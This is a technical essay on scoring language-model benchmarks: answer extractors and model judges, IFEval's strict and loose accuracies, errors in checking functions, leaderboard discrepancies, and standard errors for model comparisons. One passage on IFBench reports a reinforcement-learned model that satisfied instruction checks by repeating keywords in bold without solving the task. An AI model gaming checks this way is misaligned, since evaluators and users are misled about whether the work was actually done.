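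Version drift is more serious for judges that a company hosts, because nobody can reproduce the old verdicts if the company updates or withdraws the model. Evaluators can avoid this by using downloadable weights, fixing the prompt and decoding settings, and saving every verdict with the output it applies to. Rule libraries need the same care, because Math-Verify's treatment of percentages and of boxes with several values has changed between releases.

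Testing on more items doesn't average out a checker's systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones, with some exceptions. In one study they cite, a rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Adding more judges helps less when their mistakes overlap, and nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

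Withholding the question is the best way to address the worry that a model reader may solve it instead of comparing answers. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their encoder without the question, accuracy stayed at 93.9% on mathematics and fell only from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice. It fell from 89.2% to 84.2% on questions about a passage, because the encoder often needs the question to tell whether two phrases mean the same thing.

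### Checking a reader against hand labels

An evaluator can measure these errors by labelling a few hundred outputs by hand. The sample should include every model, task and prompt in the comparison, because the parsing-failure table shows that one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's. Molfese and colleagues' procedure is a good template. Annotators see the question, the options and the output, but not the reference answer or the model's name. They record the output's answer, or mark the output as having no valid answer and say why. Two or more people label part of the sample, and their agreement shows how well any reader can be expected to do.

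The evaluator then runs the reader on the same outputs and counts two errors separately: the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Together they determine the expected score, by a formula that Gupta and Joshi give for training rewards:

expected score = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true accuracy

With the MATH-500 error rates above, a model with a true accuracy of 30% would score 26.9% under the rule-based checker and 48.7% under the judge. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 85.1% and 81.3%. The judge overstates the weak model's accuracy and understates the strong one's, shrinking a 65-point gap to about 33 points. A single agreement figure would not show this. The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for every model, so the evaluator should check them for each model.

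If a large model supplies the labels, its own errors need checking too. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had 11 people label 3,212 outputs, and they agreed with Nemotron on 97.5%. If A is a reader's accuracy against the model's labels and r is the share of those labels that people agree with, its estimated accuracy against people is:

A × r + (1 − A) × (1 − r)

For BERT-as-a-Judge on GSM8K, A is 98.8% and r is 99.1%, which gives an estimate of 97.9%. The formula assumes that the reader's errors are independent of the labelling model's, which is doubtful because the reader was trained on that model's labels. The assumption hardly matters here, because the estimate would still be 97.9% if the reader had repeated all of the labelling model's mistakes.

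A random sample may contain few difficult cases, so it helps to add outputs with truncated reasoning, two conflicting answers, an answer corrected halfway through, or no answer at all. A model reader that returns an answer when the output contains none is guessing or solving the question itself.

### Which reader suits which answer

Different kinds of answer need different comparisons. *MARIO Eval* (2024), a toolkit for scoring mathematics, builds this into its first step by identifying the type of answer, such as an equation or an inequality, with optional help from a language model. The evidence above supports these starting points:

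| Answer | First choice | Use of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Number, as in GSM8K | Pattern, then numerical comparison | Check rejected answers |
| Expression, set or matrix, as in MATH | Equivalence checker | Check rejected answers |
| Option letter in a fixed format | Pattern | Rarely needed |
| Option letter after free reasoning | Trained reader | Restating is an alternative |
| Short free text, as in DROP | Trained reader or large judge that sees the question | Needed for most answers |

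Free text remains the hardest to score. On DROP, BERT-as-a-Judge was right on 88.2% of responses and the best large judge in the study, Gemma-3 12B, on 92.5%, so hand-checking matters most there. When a benchmark lists many accepted wordings for each answer, as TriviaQA does, restating the answer and comparing strings is a reasonable alternative. This method can still reject a correct wording missing from the list, but an evaluator can see why and add the wording.

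## Choosing among the four IFEval accuracies

IFEval needs neither an extractor nor a reader model, because each of its 25 instruction types has a checking function, a short program that takes the whole response and returns true or false. Every item lists which functions to run and with what arguments. For example, one item in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. It lists three functions:

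```
punctuation:no_comma
detectable_format:number_highlighted_sections
length_constraints:number_words
```

The first takes no arguments, the second takes the number of sections, and the third takes a word count and a relation such as "at least".

A full run produces 834 of these true-or-false results for 541 prompts. Zhou and colleagues summarise them as four accuracies, which can differ by more than ten points on the same outputs.

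### The four formulas

Prompt-level accuracy gives credit for a prompt only if the response follows all of its instructions. Instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately:

prompt-level = prompts with every instruction followed / all prompts

instruction-level = instructions followed / all instructions

Each has a strict and a loose version. The strict version runs every check once, on the response as the model wrote it. The loose version runs the check on eight versions of the response and counts the instruction as followed if any of them passes:

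loose(response, instruction) = 1 if strict(editₜ(response), instruction) = 1 for at least one t from 1 to 8

The versions come from three edits:

- removing the asterisks that Markdown uses for bold and italics
- removing the first line, in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- removing the last line, in case it is a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

The scorer applies each edit alone, each pair together and all three at once. It also checks the unedited response, so a loose score can't be lower than the strict one.

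### Three prompts and six instructions

Suppose a model answers three prompts, which have one, two and three instructions.

| Prompt | Instruction | What the model did | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use no commas | Used none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Include the word "invoice" | Included it | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | End with "Thank you for your patience." | Put the sentence in bold | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Put a title in double angle brackets | Wrote a six-word title on the first line | 1 | 1 |
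| 3 | Highlight at least three sections | Highlighted three | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Use fewer than 100 words | Wrote 104, including the title | 0 | 1 |

The strict accuracies are 1/3 (33.3%) at prompt level and 4/6 (66.7%) at instruction level. Both loose accuracies are 100%.

The loose check correctly passes the second prompt, since the model did end with the requested sentence, but it wrongly passes the third. Removing the first line leaves 98 words, which is under the limit, but it also removes the title. The title check still passes because it can use the unedited response. Each instruction can pass on a different version of the text, even if no single version satisfies them all.

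A careful human grader would accept five of the six instructions (83.3%) and two of the three prompts (66.7%). Both values lie between the corresponding strict and loose accuracies.

Zhou and colleagues give the word limit as an example of a wrong pass, so they treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Another wrong pass can occur when the model is instructed to finish with an exact phrase and no words after it. If the model adds a closing remark on a new line, the loose check deletes the remark and passes the response.

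*Add IFEval* (SandyYuan, 2026) proposed a scoring module that gives each prompt partial credit for the share of its instructions that the response follows. With strict checks, the example would score (1 + 1/2 + 2/3)/3, or 72.2%, which matches none of the four standard accuracies.

### The gap between prompts and instructions

The size of the gap depends on how many instructions the prompts contain. According to *M-IFEval* (2025), a multilingual extension of the benchmark, 305 of the original prompts have one instruction, 179 have two and 57 have three. If a model followed each instruction with the same probability p, independently of the others, its expected prompt-level accuracy would be:

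(305p + 179p² + 57p³) / 541

This gives 71.7% when p is 80% and 37.8% when p is 50%, so the gap is wider for weaker models. The formula is a good approximation for the two models Zhou and colleagues tested. From GPT-4's strict instruction-level accuracy of 83.6%, it predicts 76.4% at prompt level, and the measured value was 76.9%. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, it predicts 43.5%, and the measured value was 43.1%. But instructions in the same prompt aren't independent, which affects the standard error.

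Instruction-level accuracy is usually higher than prompt-level accuracy, but it can be lower. A model that failed every instruction in the 57 prompts with three instructions, and followed all the others, would score 89.5% at prompt level and 79.5% at instruction level.

The two levels can also rank models differently. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways, some of which train the model to predict more than one token at a time. The version trained with plain multi-token prediction satisfied more prompts than the version trained with a method called Medusa (379 versus 375) but fewer instructions (644 versus 646). The study's own method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.22 points at prompt level and 0.96 at instruction level, or 12 more prompts but only 8 more instructions, which is possible because its remaining failures fell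 in fewer prompts.

### Published values for five models

The table gives the four accuracies in per cent, with their unweighted mean. The rows for AutoIF, a training method from 2024, come from HyperAI's *Instruction Following On Ifeval*, a page that collects published results. The last row shows the ordinary fine-tuned model from the 2026 study, which reports only strict values.

| Model | Prompt, strict | Instruction, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, loose | Mean of four |
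|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 76.9 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.4 | 81.3 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1 | 55.8 | 47.0 | 59.1 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3 70B with AutoIF | 80.2 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 90.4 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2 72B with AutoIF | 80.2 | 86.1 | 82.3 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned (2026) | 70.2 | 77.6 | | | |

PaLM 2 S scores 43% or 59%, depending on which accuracy is reported. The two AutoIF models tie at 80.2% on the strictest measure, but Llama leads by 3.3 points when responses are edited before checking. Its responses were probably more likely to fail only because of bold type or an extra line, though some that pass after editing may not have followed the instructions.

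Reading the rescued responses would settle this, and there are usually few of them. GPT-4's loose gain at prompt level was only 13 prompts.

### What developers quote

Prompt-level strict accuracy is the most common choice in recent model reports. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for 46 models and lists DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 as models whose developers also use it. GPT-5 scored 95.9% in its tests. LLM Reference, a site that records published scores, quotes the 2026 model card of Sarvam-105B, which reports 96.5% prompt-level strict accuracy in thinking mode, averaged over four samples.

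Other developers have chosen differently. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the mean of all four accuracies. *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives loose and strict prompt-level scores side by side, for example 88.4% and 83.7% for GPT-4o. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) says only "accuracy", so a reader can't tell which of the four it reports.

The names can mislead too. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* calls a whole prompt an "instruction" and a single instruction a "constraint", so its "Acc_ins" is prompt-level accuracy, though it looks like instruction-level. The InternLM2 report calls the instruction-level scores "instance-level", which a reader could easily take to mean prompt-level.

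Prompt-level strict accuracy is the best default for a headline score. It allows comparison with most recent reports, and it counts a response as correct only if it follows every instruction in the prompt, which is usually what a user wants. Instruction-level accuracy is more useful for finding which instructions a model fails, especially when the evaluator splits it by instruction type. The mean of the four accuracies is hard to interpret because it mixes shares of prompts with shares of instructions. One run produces all four values, so there is little reason to publish fewer.

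### Why Llama-2-7B had two scores

In the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, the user schnell18 tried to recompute Llama-2-7B's results on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard listed 25.19 for IFEval, but schnell18 got 18.48 from the same stored results file.

Rescaling for chance couldn't explain the difference, because it leaves IFEval scores unchanged, as Hugging Face notes.

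The results file contained two strict accuracies: 0.1848 at prompt level and 0.3189 at instruction level. Another user, Chahnwoo, noticed that the documentation mentioned both and suggested that the leaderboard had averaged them:

(18.484 + 31.894) / 2 = 25.189

This matches the published number to two decimal places. Chahnwoo offered it as a guess, but such a close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Pooling the counts instead (100 prompts plus 266 instructions, out of a combined 1,375) would give 26.62, which doesn't match.

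The leaderboard's IFEval column was the mean of the two strict accuracies, while 18.48 was the prompt-level strict accuracy alone. Both numbers are correct, but a paper that compares the leaderboard's 25.19 with its own prompt-level score for another model gives Llama-2-7B a 6.7-point advantage. The leaderboard's overall score averaged six benchmarks, so using the mean instead of the prompt-level accuracy accounts for about 1.1 points of Llama-2-7B's overall 8.72.

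The averaging also means that a leaderboard score alone can't be converted to prompt-level accuracy, because two models with the same mean can have different gaps between the levels. The stored results files contain both values, so they are a better basis for comparisons.

### Prompts that disagree with their checks

A checking function is objective in that it always gives the same result for the same text, but it can still be wrong or test something other than what the prompt asked for.

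Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval's prompts by hand and with the help of reports from its users. They list 49 prompts that they revised, or 9% of the benchmark:

| Problem | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The check requires English, but the prompt doesn't mention it | 29 | A reply in capital letters only |
| The check requires two different responses, but the prompt says only "two" | 4 | Two jokes about rockets |
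| The check requires an exact number, but the prompt says "at least" | 1 | At least five sections |
| The prompt allows only one language but requires English keywords | 3 | A joke in Swahili with "thursday" in it |
| The arguments contradict the prompt | 5 | The letter "o" at least six times, checked as fewer than six |
| The prompt contains a typing error | 1 | "Exactly 6" asterisks, followed by seven |
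| The instructions are incompatible | 6 | Repeat a request that contains a comma, but use no commas |

One IFEval prompt asked for the "#" character at least four times, which the original function couldn't check because it accepted only the letters a to z.

Most of these faults rarely matter. For example, a model will normally answer an English prompt in English even if the prompt doesn't ask it to. But a model that followed its instructions exactly would fail the five prompts with contradictory arguments, and no response could pass the strict check on the six incompatible prompts. These 11 prompts account for 2.0 points. A model that scores 96.5% fails about 19 prompts, so on the original data, errors in the benchmark could explain more than half of its failures.

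The loose check can pass responses to some of the incompatible prompts. If the model repeats the request on its first line and writes the rest without commas, the repetition check passes on the full text and the comma check passes with the first line removed.

Dong and colleagues used the revised prompts in their experiments, so their 95.9% for GPT-5 is not quite comparable with scores on the original set. The same problem may affect other corrected copies. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, for instance, uses a fork of the official scoring package, so a careful report should name the version of the checks as well as the metric.

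### Errors in the checking functions

Markdown causes many false failures, as it does in answer extraction. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) audited 30 checks similar to IFEval's and found that 5,733 of 55,962 reported failures, or 10.2%, were wrong. In one case, a model wrote a correct acrostic with the initial letters in bold, and the check read asterisks instead of the letters. Code blocks also caused errors in checks that count sentences. Ten of the 30 checks had no errors, so an evaluator can concentrate on those that parse text structure.

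*CAPITU* (2026), a similar benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, compared 100 automatic results with a human's judgement. The human agreed with all 53 passes but overturned eight of the 47 failures. CAPITU therefore describes its scores as lower bounds, which seems fair, although finding no errors in 53 passes is still compatible with a few per cent of passes being wrong. It estimates that repairs would add 1 to 2 points for most models. Because 17% of the sampled failures were wrong, a model with many failures could gain more than a model with few.

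Correcting the checks can change comparisons between scores as well as the scores themselves. *Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026) tested a program that checks a model's answer to a Chinese prompt and asks for a rewrite if it breaks an instruction. For instructions that required parsing the answer's structure, more than half of the "violated" results were wrong. With corrected checks, the number of fully compliant answers out of 329 rose from 160 to 167 (2.1 points) for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 141 to 170 (8.8 points) for a reasoning model. The measured benefit of the program shrank for every model, though it remained large.

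*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found that one of its checks counted the opening line of a code block as a title, so it fixed the check and re-scored the saved responses. After the fix, 18 of the 19 audited checks agreed with every hand label.

Replacing the functions with a large model wouldn't solve the problem, because models are poor at counting. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 had trouble checking word counts, and that each of the existing methods it compared had an error rate of around 10% in at least one direction. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave inflated scores compared with rule-based checks, and that the inflation grew with the number of instructions. It is better to use a model to flag suspicious failures for a person to read.

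### Leftover reasoning and cut-off responses

If the harness fails to strip the model's reasoning, or the generation cap cuts off the response, the effect on an IFEval check depends on the instruction:

| Instruction | Reasoning left in | Response cut off |
|---|---|---|
| At least N words | May pass wrongly | May fail |
| At most N words | May fail | May pass wrongly |
| No commas, or no forbidden words | May fail | May pass wrongly |
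| Include a keyword | May pass wrongly | May fail |
| Finish with an exact phrase | Usually no effect | Fails |
| Whole response in JSON or quotation marks | Fails | Fails |
| Exact number of bullet points | May fail | May fail |

Some of these errors raise the score and others lower it, so the total may look plausible. Splitting instruction-level accuracy by instruction type makes the errors easier to see. If accuracy drops sharply on ending phrases and JSON but stays high on "no commas", truncation is a likely cause.

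Loose scoring helps little when reasoning is left in the response, because it removes only one line from each end and reasoning usually runs to many more. It can help when the extra text is a single line. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of valid JSON after the line "Sure, here is the answer:", which fails the strict check and passes the loose one.

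Stripping unfinished reasoning can leave an empty response, which would satisfy instructions to avoid commas, forbidden words or capital letters, or to stay under a word limit. The scoring code therefore has to fail empty responses explicitly.

Yuan found that incompatible instructions made a reasoning model loop until it had used up its token budget. The six IFEval prompts with incompatible instructions may also cause truncation this way, so a few truncated responses don't necessarily mean that the token cap is too low. Caps for published IFEval scores range from 2,048 tokens in the fine-tuning study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 65,536 in the Sarvam model card.

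### Successors to IFEval

Top IFEval scores exceed 95%, which leaves little room to separate the best models. High scores may also reflect training on its 25 instruction types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types and keeps the strict and loose checks. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. The paper describes 300 prompts, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page lists 294 items, so a report should state how many it used.

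Pyatkin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model to follow checkable instructions. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general response quality. In an extreme example, a model was asked to solve a problem about flower prices, use certain keywords and highlight six sections. It just repeated the keywords in bold, and IFEval's checks would not detect the missing solution.

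Dong and colleagues kept the original instruction types and varied the prompts. Their IFEval++ adds nine variants of each prompt, some reworded and others with a different number or an additional request, and a model gets credit only if it passes all ten prompts. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 92.1% on single prompts, 85.6% when it had to pass the same prompt ten times with random sampling, and 71.0% when it had to pass the original and all nine variants. Random sampling alone therefore doesn't explain its failures on the variants.

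Other successors add harder or different demands. ManyIFEval, from *When Instructions Multiply*, combines more instructions in each prompt. M-IFEval covers Spanish, French and Japanese. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that conflict with patterns learned in training, and *LIFT* (2026) adds requirements about content and instructions that apply to only part of a response. These benchmarks are better suited than IFEval to comparing strong models, but their checks are newer and probably contain some errors too.

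## Standard errors and what they leave out

A model that scores 90% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K would probably score slightly more or less on 1,319 other problems of the same kind. Harnesses print a standard error beside each score to show how large this chance variation is likely to be. The standard error doesn't account for the choice of extractor, stop sequence or prompt, which can change a score much more.

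### The number beside the score

Let each item score be 1 or 0, and let p be the mean of n such scores. The sample variance adds up the squared distances from p and divides by n − 1. There are np ones at a distance of 1 − p and n(1 − p) zeros at a distance of p, so the squares add up to np(1 − p). Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the mean:

variance = np(1 − p) / (n − 1)

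standard error = √(variance / n) = √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* shows this calculation in the code, which divides the sample standard deviation by √n whenever the score is a plain mean.

In a forum post in *score gap between leaderboard and local running*, fzzhang reports a GSM8K run of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with an exact-match score of 0.7688 and a standard error of 0.0116. With n = 1,319, the formula gives the same standard error, √(0.7688 × 0.2312 / 1,318) = 0.0116. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 74.6% to 79.2%.

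fzzhang was writing because the Open LLM Leaderboard listed the same model at 39.95%. The gap of 36.9 points is more than 30 standard errors, and both runs used the same benchmark. A maintainer suspected that fzzhang had used a newer version of the harness. The leaderboard's old version still had the colon among its stop strings, which may well explain the gap, though nobody in the thread confirmed it.

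### What the formula covers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set of similar questions. The score on question i then has two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts, and εᵢ is the random difference between one attempt's score and that average. The standard error covers the random draw of questions and, if the model samples its answers at random, the random variation between attempts. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, only the draw of questions remains. Everything else is treated as fixed, because the standard error is calculated only from p and n.

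The table shows the formula's results for Verma's three extraction rules, which were all applied to the same outputs, and for the separate run capped at 8 generated tokens.

| Setting | Correct of 1,319 | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | 1,192 | 90.37% | 0.81 points |
| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% | 0.90 points |
| Phrase or equals sign, then last number | 720 | 54.59% | 1.37 points |
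| Cap of 8 tokens | 1 | 0.08% | 0.08 points |

The run with the worst fault has the smallest standard error. The standard error depends on p(1 − p), where p is the score, and this product is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. An extractor that changes the score can therefore change the standard error too, so a smaller standard error doesn't mean that the extractor is more reliable. If a fault brought the score down to exactly 0, the harness would report a standard error of 0.

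*Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's harness Inspect, recommends the Wilson interval instead for scores close to 0% or 100% and for small sets of items. For one correct answer in 1,319, the Wilson interval runs from 0.01% to 0.43%. This is a better interval, but it is still far below the 93% that the same model reached with a high enough cap.

### Comparing two scores on the same items

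The marker rule and the last-number rule differ by 33 correct answers, or 2.50 points. Their 95% intervals, 86.1% to 89.6% and 88.8% to 92.0%, overlap, so a reader might conclude that the difference could be chance. The same Inspect guide suggests using confidence intervals to decide whether two models' accuracies overlap.

Whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of a difference even when two scores come from separate sets of items. The 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference exceeds 1.96 × (0.90 + 0.81), or 3.4 points. But chance errors in two independent scores partly cancel, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.90² + 0.81²), or 1.21 points. A difference of 2.4 points is therefore enough to be significant at the 5% level, and the 2.50-point difference would just pass.

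When both scores come from the same items, even 1.21 is usually too large. An easy set of problems raises both scores together, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared luck. Miller therefore recommends subtracting item by item first and taking the standard error of the differences. For scores of 0 and 1, each difference is 1, 0 or −1. If only the first rule is right on b items and only the second on c items, the formula becomes:

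difference = (c − b) / n

paired standard error = √[(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / (n(n − 1))]

If the 33 extra answers are the only items on which Verma's two rules disagree, b is 0 and c is 33. The paired standard error is then 0.43 points, and the difference is almost six times as large. Verma doesn't report b and c, though, and other values give the same totals:

| Only marker rule right (b) | Only last-number rule right (c) | Difference | Paired standard error | Ratio |
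|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 2.50 points | 0.43 points | 5.8 |
| 20 | 53 | 2.50 points | 0.64 points | 3.9 |
| 100 | 133 | 2.50 points | 1.16 points | 2.2 |

The last row is close to the 1.21 points for independent scores. Two rules applied to the same text are unlikely to disagree that often, but only the item-level results can rule it out, which is another reason to publish them.

The 2.50-point difference is exact for these outputs, because the text was identical and only the rule changed. The paired standard error describes how much the difference might vary on new problems, not which rule is right.

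Miller uses two fictional models to show how pairing can change a decision. Dreadnought beats Galleon by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, while Galleon wins by 2.5 on MATH, so Dreadnought seems the better choice. The paired standard errors of these differences are 2.1, 1.7 and 0.7 points respectively, so only Galleon's win on MATH is larger than chance would readily explain.

Readers often have two published scores but no item-level data. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, computed paired errors for all pairs of models on many benchmarks and found a rule of thumb for this case. When two models have similar accuracy and each answers once per question, the standard error of their difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. On GSM8K at 90% accuracy, that is about 0.8 points, so a difference below about 1.6 points is weak evidence that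 one model is better. This rule is for comparing models and would be far too cautious for comparing two extractors applied to the same text.

The same figure helps in planning a run. For a run to detect a true difference 80% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.3 points in this example. In a worked example with different assumptions, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 independent questions.

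### When extraction failures coincide

The items an extractor fails on also affect a paired comparison. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on all but 60 GSM8K problems. Only the first model solves 40 of those, and only the second solves the other 20. The difference is 1.5 points with a paired standard error of 0.59, which is reasonable evidence that the first model is better.

Now suppose the extractor misses 100 correct answers from each model, all on problems that both models solved. Both scores fall by 7.6 points. If it misses the same 100 problems for both models, the number of disagreements and the paired standard error don't change. If it misses a different 100 for each model, there are 200 more disagreements. The difference is still 1.5 points, but its standard error rises to 1.22, which leaves little evidence that one model is better.

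An extractor can have the same average effect on two models' scores and still hide a real difference between them. Extraction is more likely to fail on the same problems for both models when something in the problem causes the failure, such as an answer in dollars, and on different problems when the models have different writing habits.

### IFEval and items that come in groups

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Benchmarks often break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one problem into several languages. Miller corrects for it with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of items in the same group:

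clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items within each group. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's measurements on Anthropic models, the standard error grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 problems, each in several languages.

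IFEval's results are grouped by prompt. Prompt-level accuracy has one result per prompt, so the ordinary standard error formula works. GPT-4's strict prompt-level accuracy of 76.9% has a standard error of 1.81 points. Instruction-level accuracy uses 834 results from 541 responses, and results from the same response can fail together, for example when the generation cap cuts the response off.

The damage has a limit, because few prompts have many instructions. The 179 prompts with two instructions supply two ordered pairs each, and the 57 with three supply six each, for a total of 700. If ρ is the correlation between results from the same prompt, then:

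clustered SE = ordinary SE × √(1 + 700ρ/834)

GPT-4's strict instruction-level accuracy of 83.6% has an ordinary standard error of 1.28 points. Clustering by prompt would raise the error to 1.44 points if the correlation between results on the same prompt (ρ) were 0.3, and to 1.74 if GPT-4 followed either all or none of the instructions in each prompt. GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy was within half a point of the value expected if instructions were independent, so its clustered error is probably near the low end of this range.

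Harnesses differ in how they report standard errors for prompt-level and instruction-level scores. Inspect Evals uses the ordinary formula for the prompt-level scores and clusters by prompt for the instruction-level ones. Older versions of the LM Evaluation Harness print "N/A" as the standard error for instruction-level accuracies. Newer versions compute a bootstrap error for every score that isn't a plain mean. The harness draws n items at random with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this many times and takes the standard deviation of the recomputed scores. For instruction-level accuracy, this should draw whole prompts with all their instructions, which would account for the clustering automatically.

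The mean of the four IFEval accuracies needs more care, because all four come from the same responses and their errors aren't independent. Inspect Evals solves this by giving each instruction a combined score:

½ × (instruction score + (n̄ / nₚ) × prompt score)

Both scores are averages of strict and loose results. Here nₚ is the number of instructions in the prompt, and n̄ is the average number per prompt, about 1.54. The ratio n̄/nₚ keeps a prompt with three instructions from counting three times in the prompt-level half. The mean of the combined scores equals the mean of the four accuracies, so the usual clustered formula applies to that mean.

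### BBH and pooled tasks

For a size-weighted group score, the default in lm-evaluation-harness' *Groups & Benchmarks*, the LM Evaluation Harness computes the standard error by pooling the variances of the tasks. CBU statistics Wiki's *How do I obtain a pooled mean standard error?* gives the formula, where task k has nₖ questions and variance Vₖ:

pooled V = Σ (nₖ − 1)Vₖ / Σ (nₖ − 1)

pooled standard error = √(pooled V / Σ nₖ)

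In the earlier BBH example, the model's task scores ranged from 40% to 80%, with a size-weighted average of 72.3%. The pooled standard error of that average is 0.53 points. Applying the ordinary formula to all the questions as a single sample gives 0.55 points, because the result also includes the variation between tasks.

Both values describe how much the score would vary with new questions from the same 27 tasks. Estimating how the model would do on other reasoning tasks requires treating the tasks themselves as the sample. Clustering by task gives a standard error of 2.3 points in this example, about four times as large. Even that is rough, because Suzgun and colleagues chose the tasks for being hard rather than at random. For comparing two models on BBH itself, a paired standard error over the questions is the right choice.

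A missing full stop on the bracket task would lower this model's average by 3.1 points, or nearly six pooled standard errors. The standard error printed beside the average would stay almost the same.

### Repeated answers and seeds

When a model samples its answers at random, a different random seed gives a somewhat different score. Answering each question K times and averaging reduces this part of the error but not the part that comes from the draw of questions:

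standard error² = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x) measures how much the model's average score differs between questions, and E[σ²] is the variance of a single attempt at a question, averaged over all questions. Miller gives an example in which question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the benchmark score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Further sampling can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

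Sampling several answers per question often helps more in comparisons between models. Wang found that random variation in the answers usually contributed more to the paired error than the sampling of questions did. Its contribution was roughly twice as large on MATH-500, estimated from about 1,000 answers per question. At that ratio, using 16 answers per question instead of one would halve the total paired error.

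The K answers to a question aren't K independent items. Treating 10 answers to each of 1,319 problems as 13,190 items would make the standard error far too small. Each question's scores have to be averaged first, which Inspect does by default but the LM Evaluation Harness does only with `reduction: mean`. According to the harness's documentation, a task can set `repeats: 64`, but the default reduction, `take_first`, scores only the first answer, so the other 63 use compute without affecting the score. The temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also needs checking, because Ecosyste.ms lists a change in version 0.4.9 that made it 0 by default for vLLM. At that setting the repeats will be nearly identical.

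Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. This removes the variance between repeated answers to the same question, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated answers can no longer reduce the total. Wang found a similar tradeoff on CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what code does. Most of the paired error came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

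The spread of scores over seeds can't replace the standard error, because it leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of problems. Suppose a model always solves 1,142 GSM8K problems, always fails 77, and has an even chance on the other 100. Its scores will average 90.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points over seeds. The mean of five runs then has a standard deviation of only 0.17 points, and a paper might print "90.4 ± 0.2". That ± 0.2 covers only reruns on the same problems. On new problems, the standard error would still be about 0.8 points, because rerunning the same questions doesn't make them more representative. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh warn that papers are sometimes unclear about what their error bars are, so the caption should state whether they show variation over seeds or over problems.

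### Variation between settings

Changing the prompt can affect a benchmark score far more than changing the seed. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five solved examples in five different orders. The scores were 35.8%, 48.0%, 51.0%, 68.9% and 69.8%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but the standard deviation of the five scores is 14.5 points. The examples' original order, which most evaluators would have used by default, gave the lowest score.

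Some of the low scores may reflect wrongly formatted answers more than lost knowledge, since the related Qwen3-14B scored above 75% with a suitable set-up. Five orders of one prompt on one model are also too few to estimate a typical effect. But an evaluator who had run only the original order would have reported 35.8% with a standard error of 1.5, which does not account for the variation between prompt orders.

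Using four times as many questions would halve the standard error but would not change the effect of example order. Nor would it change the differences between engines. Verma cites a survey in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five engines.

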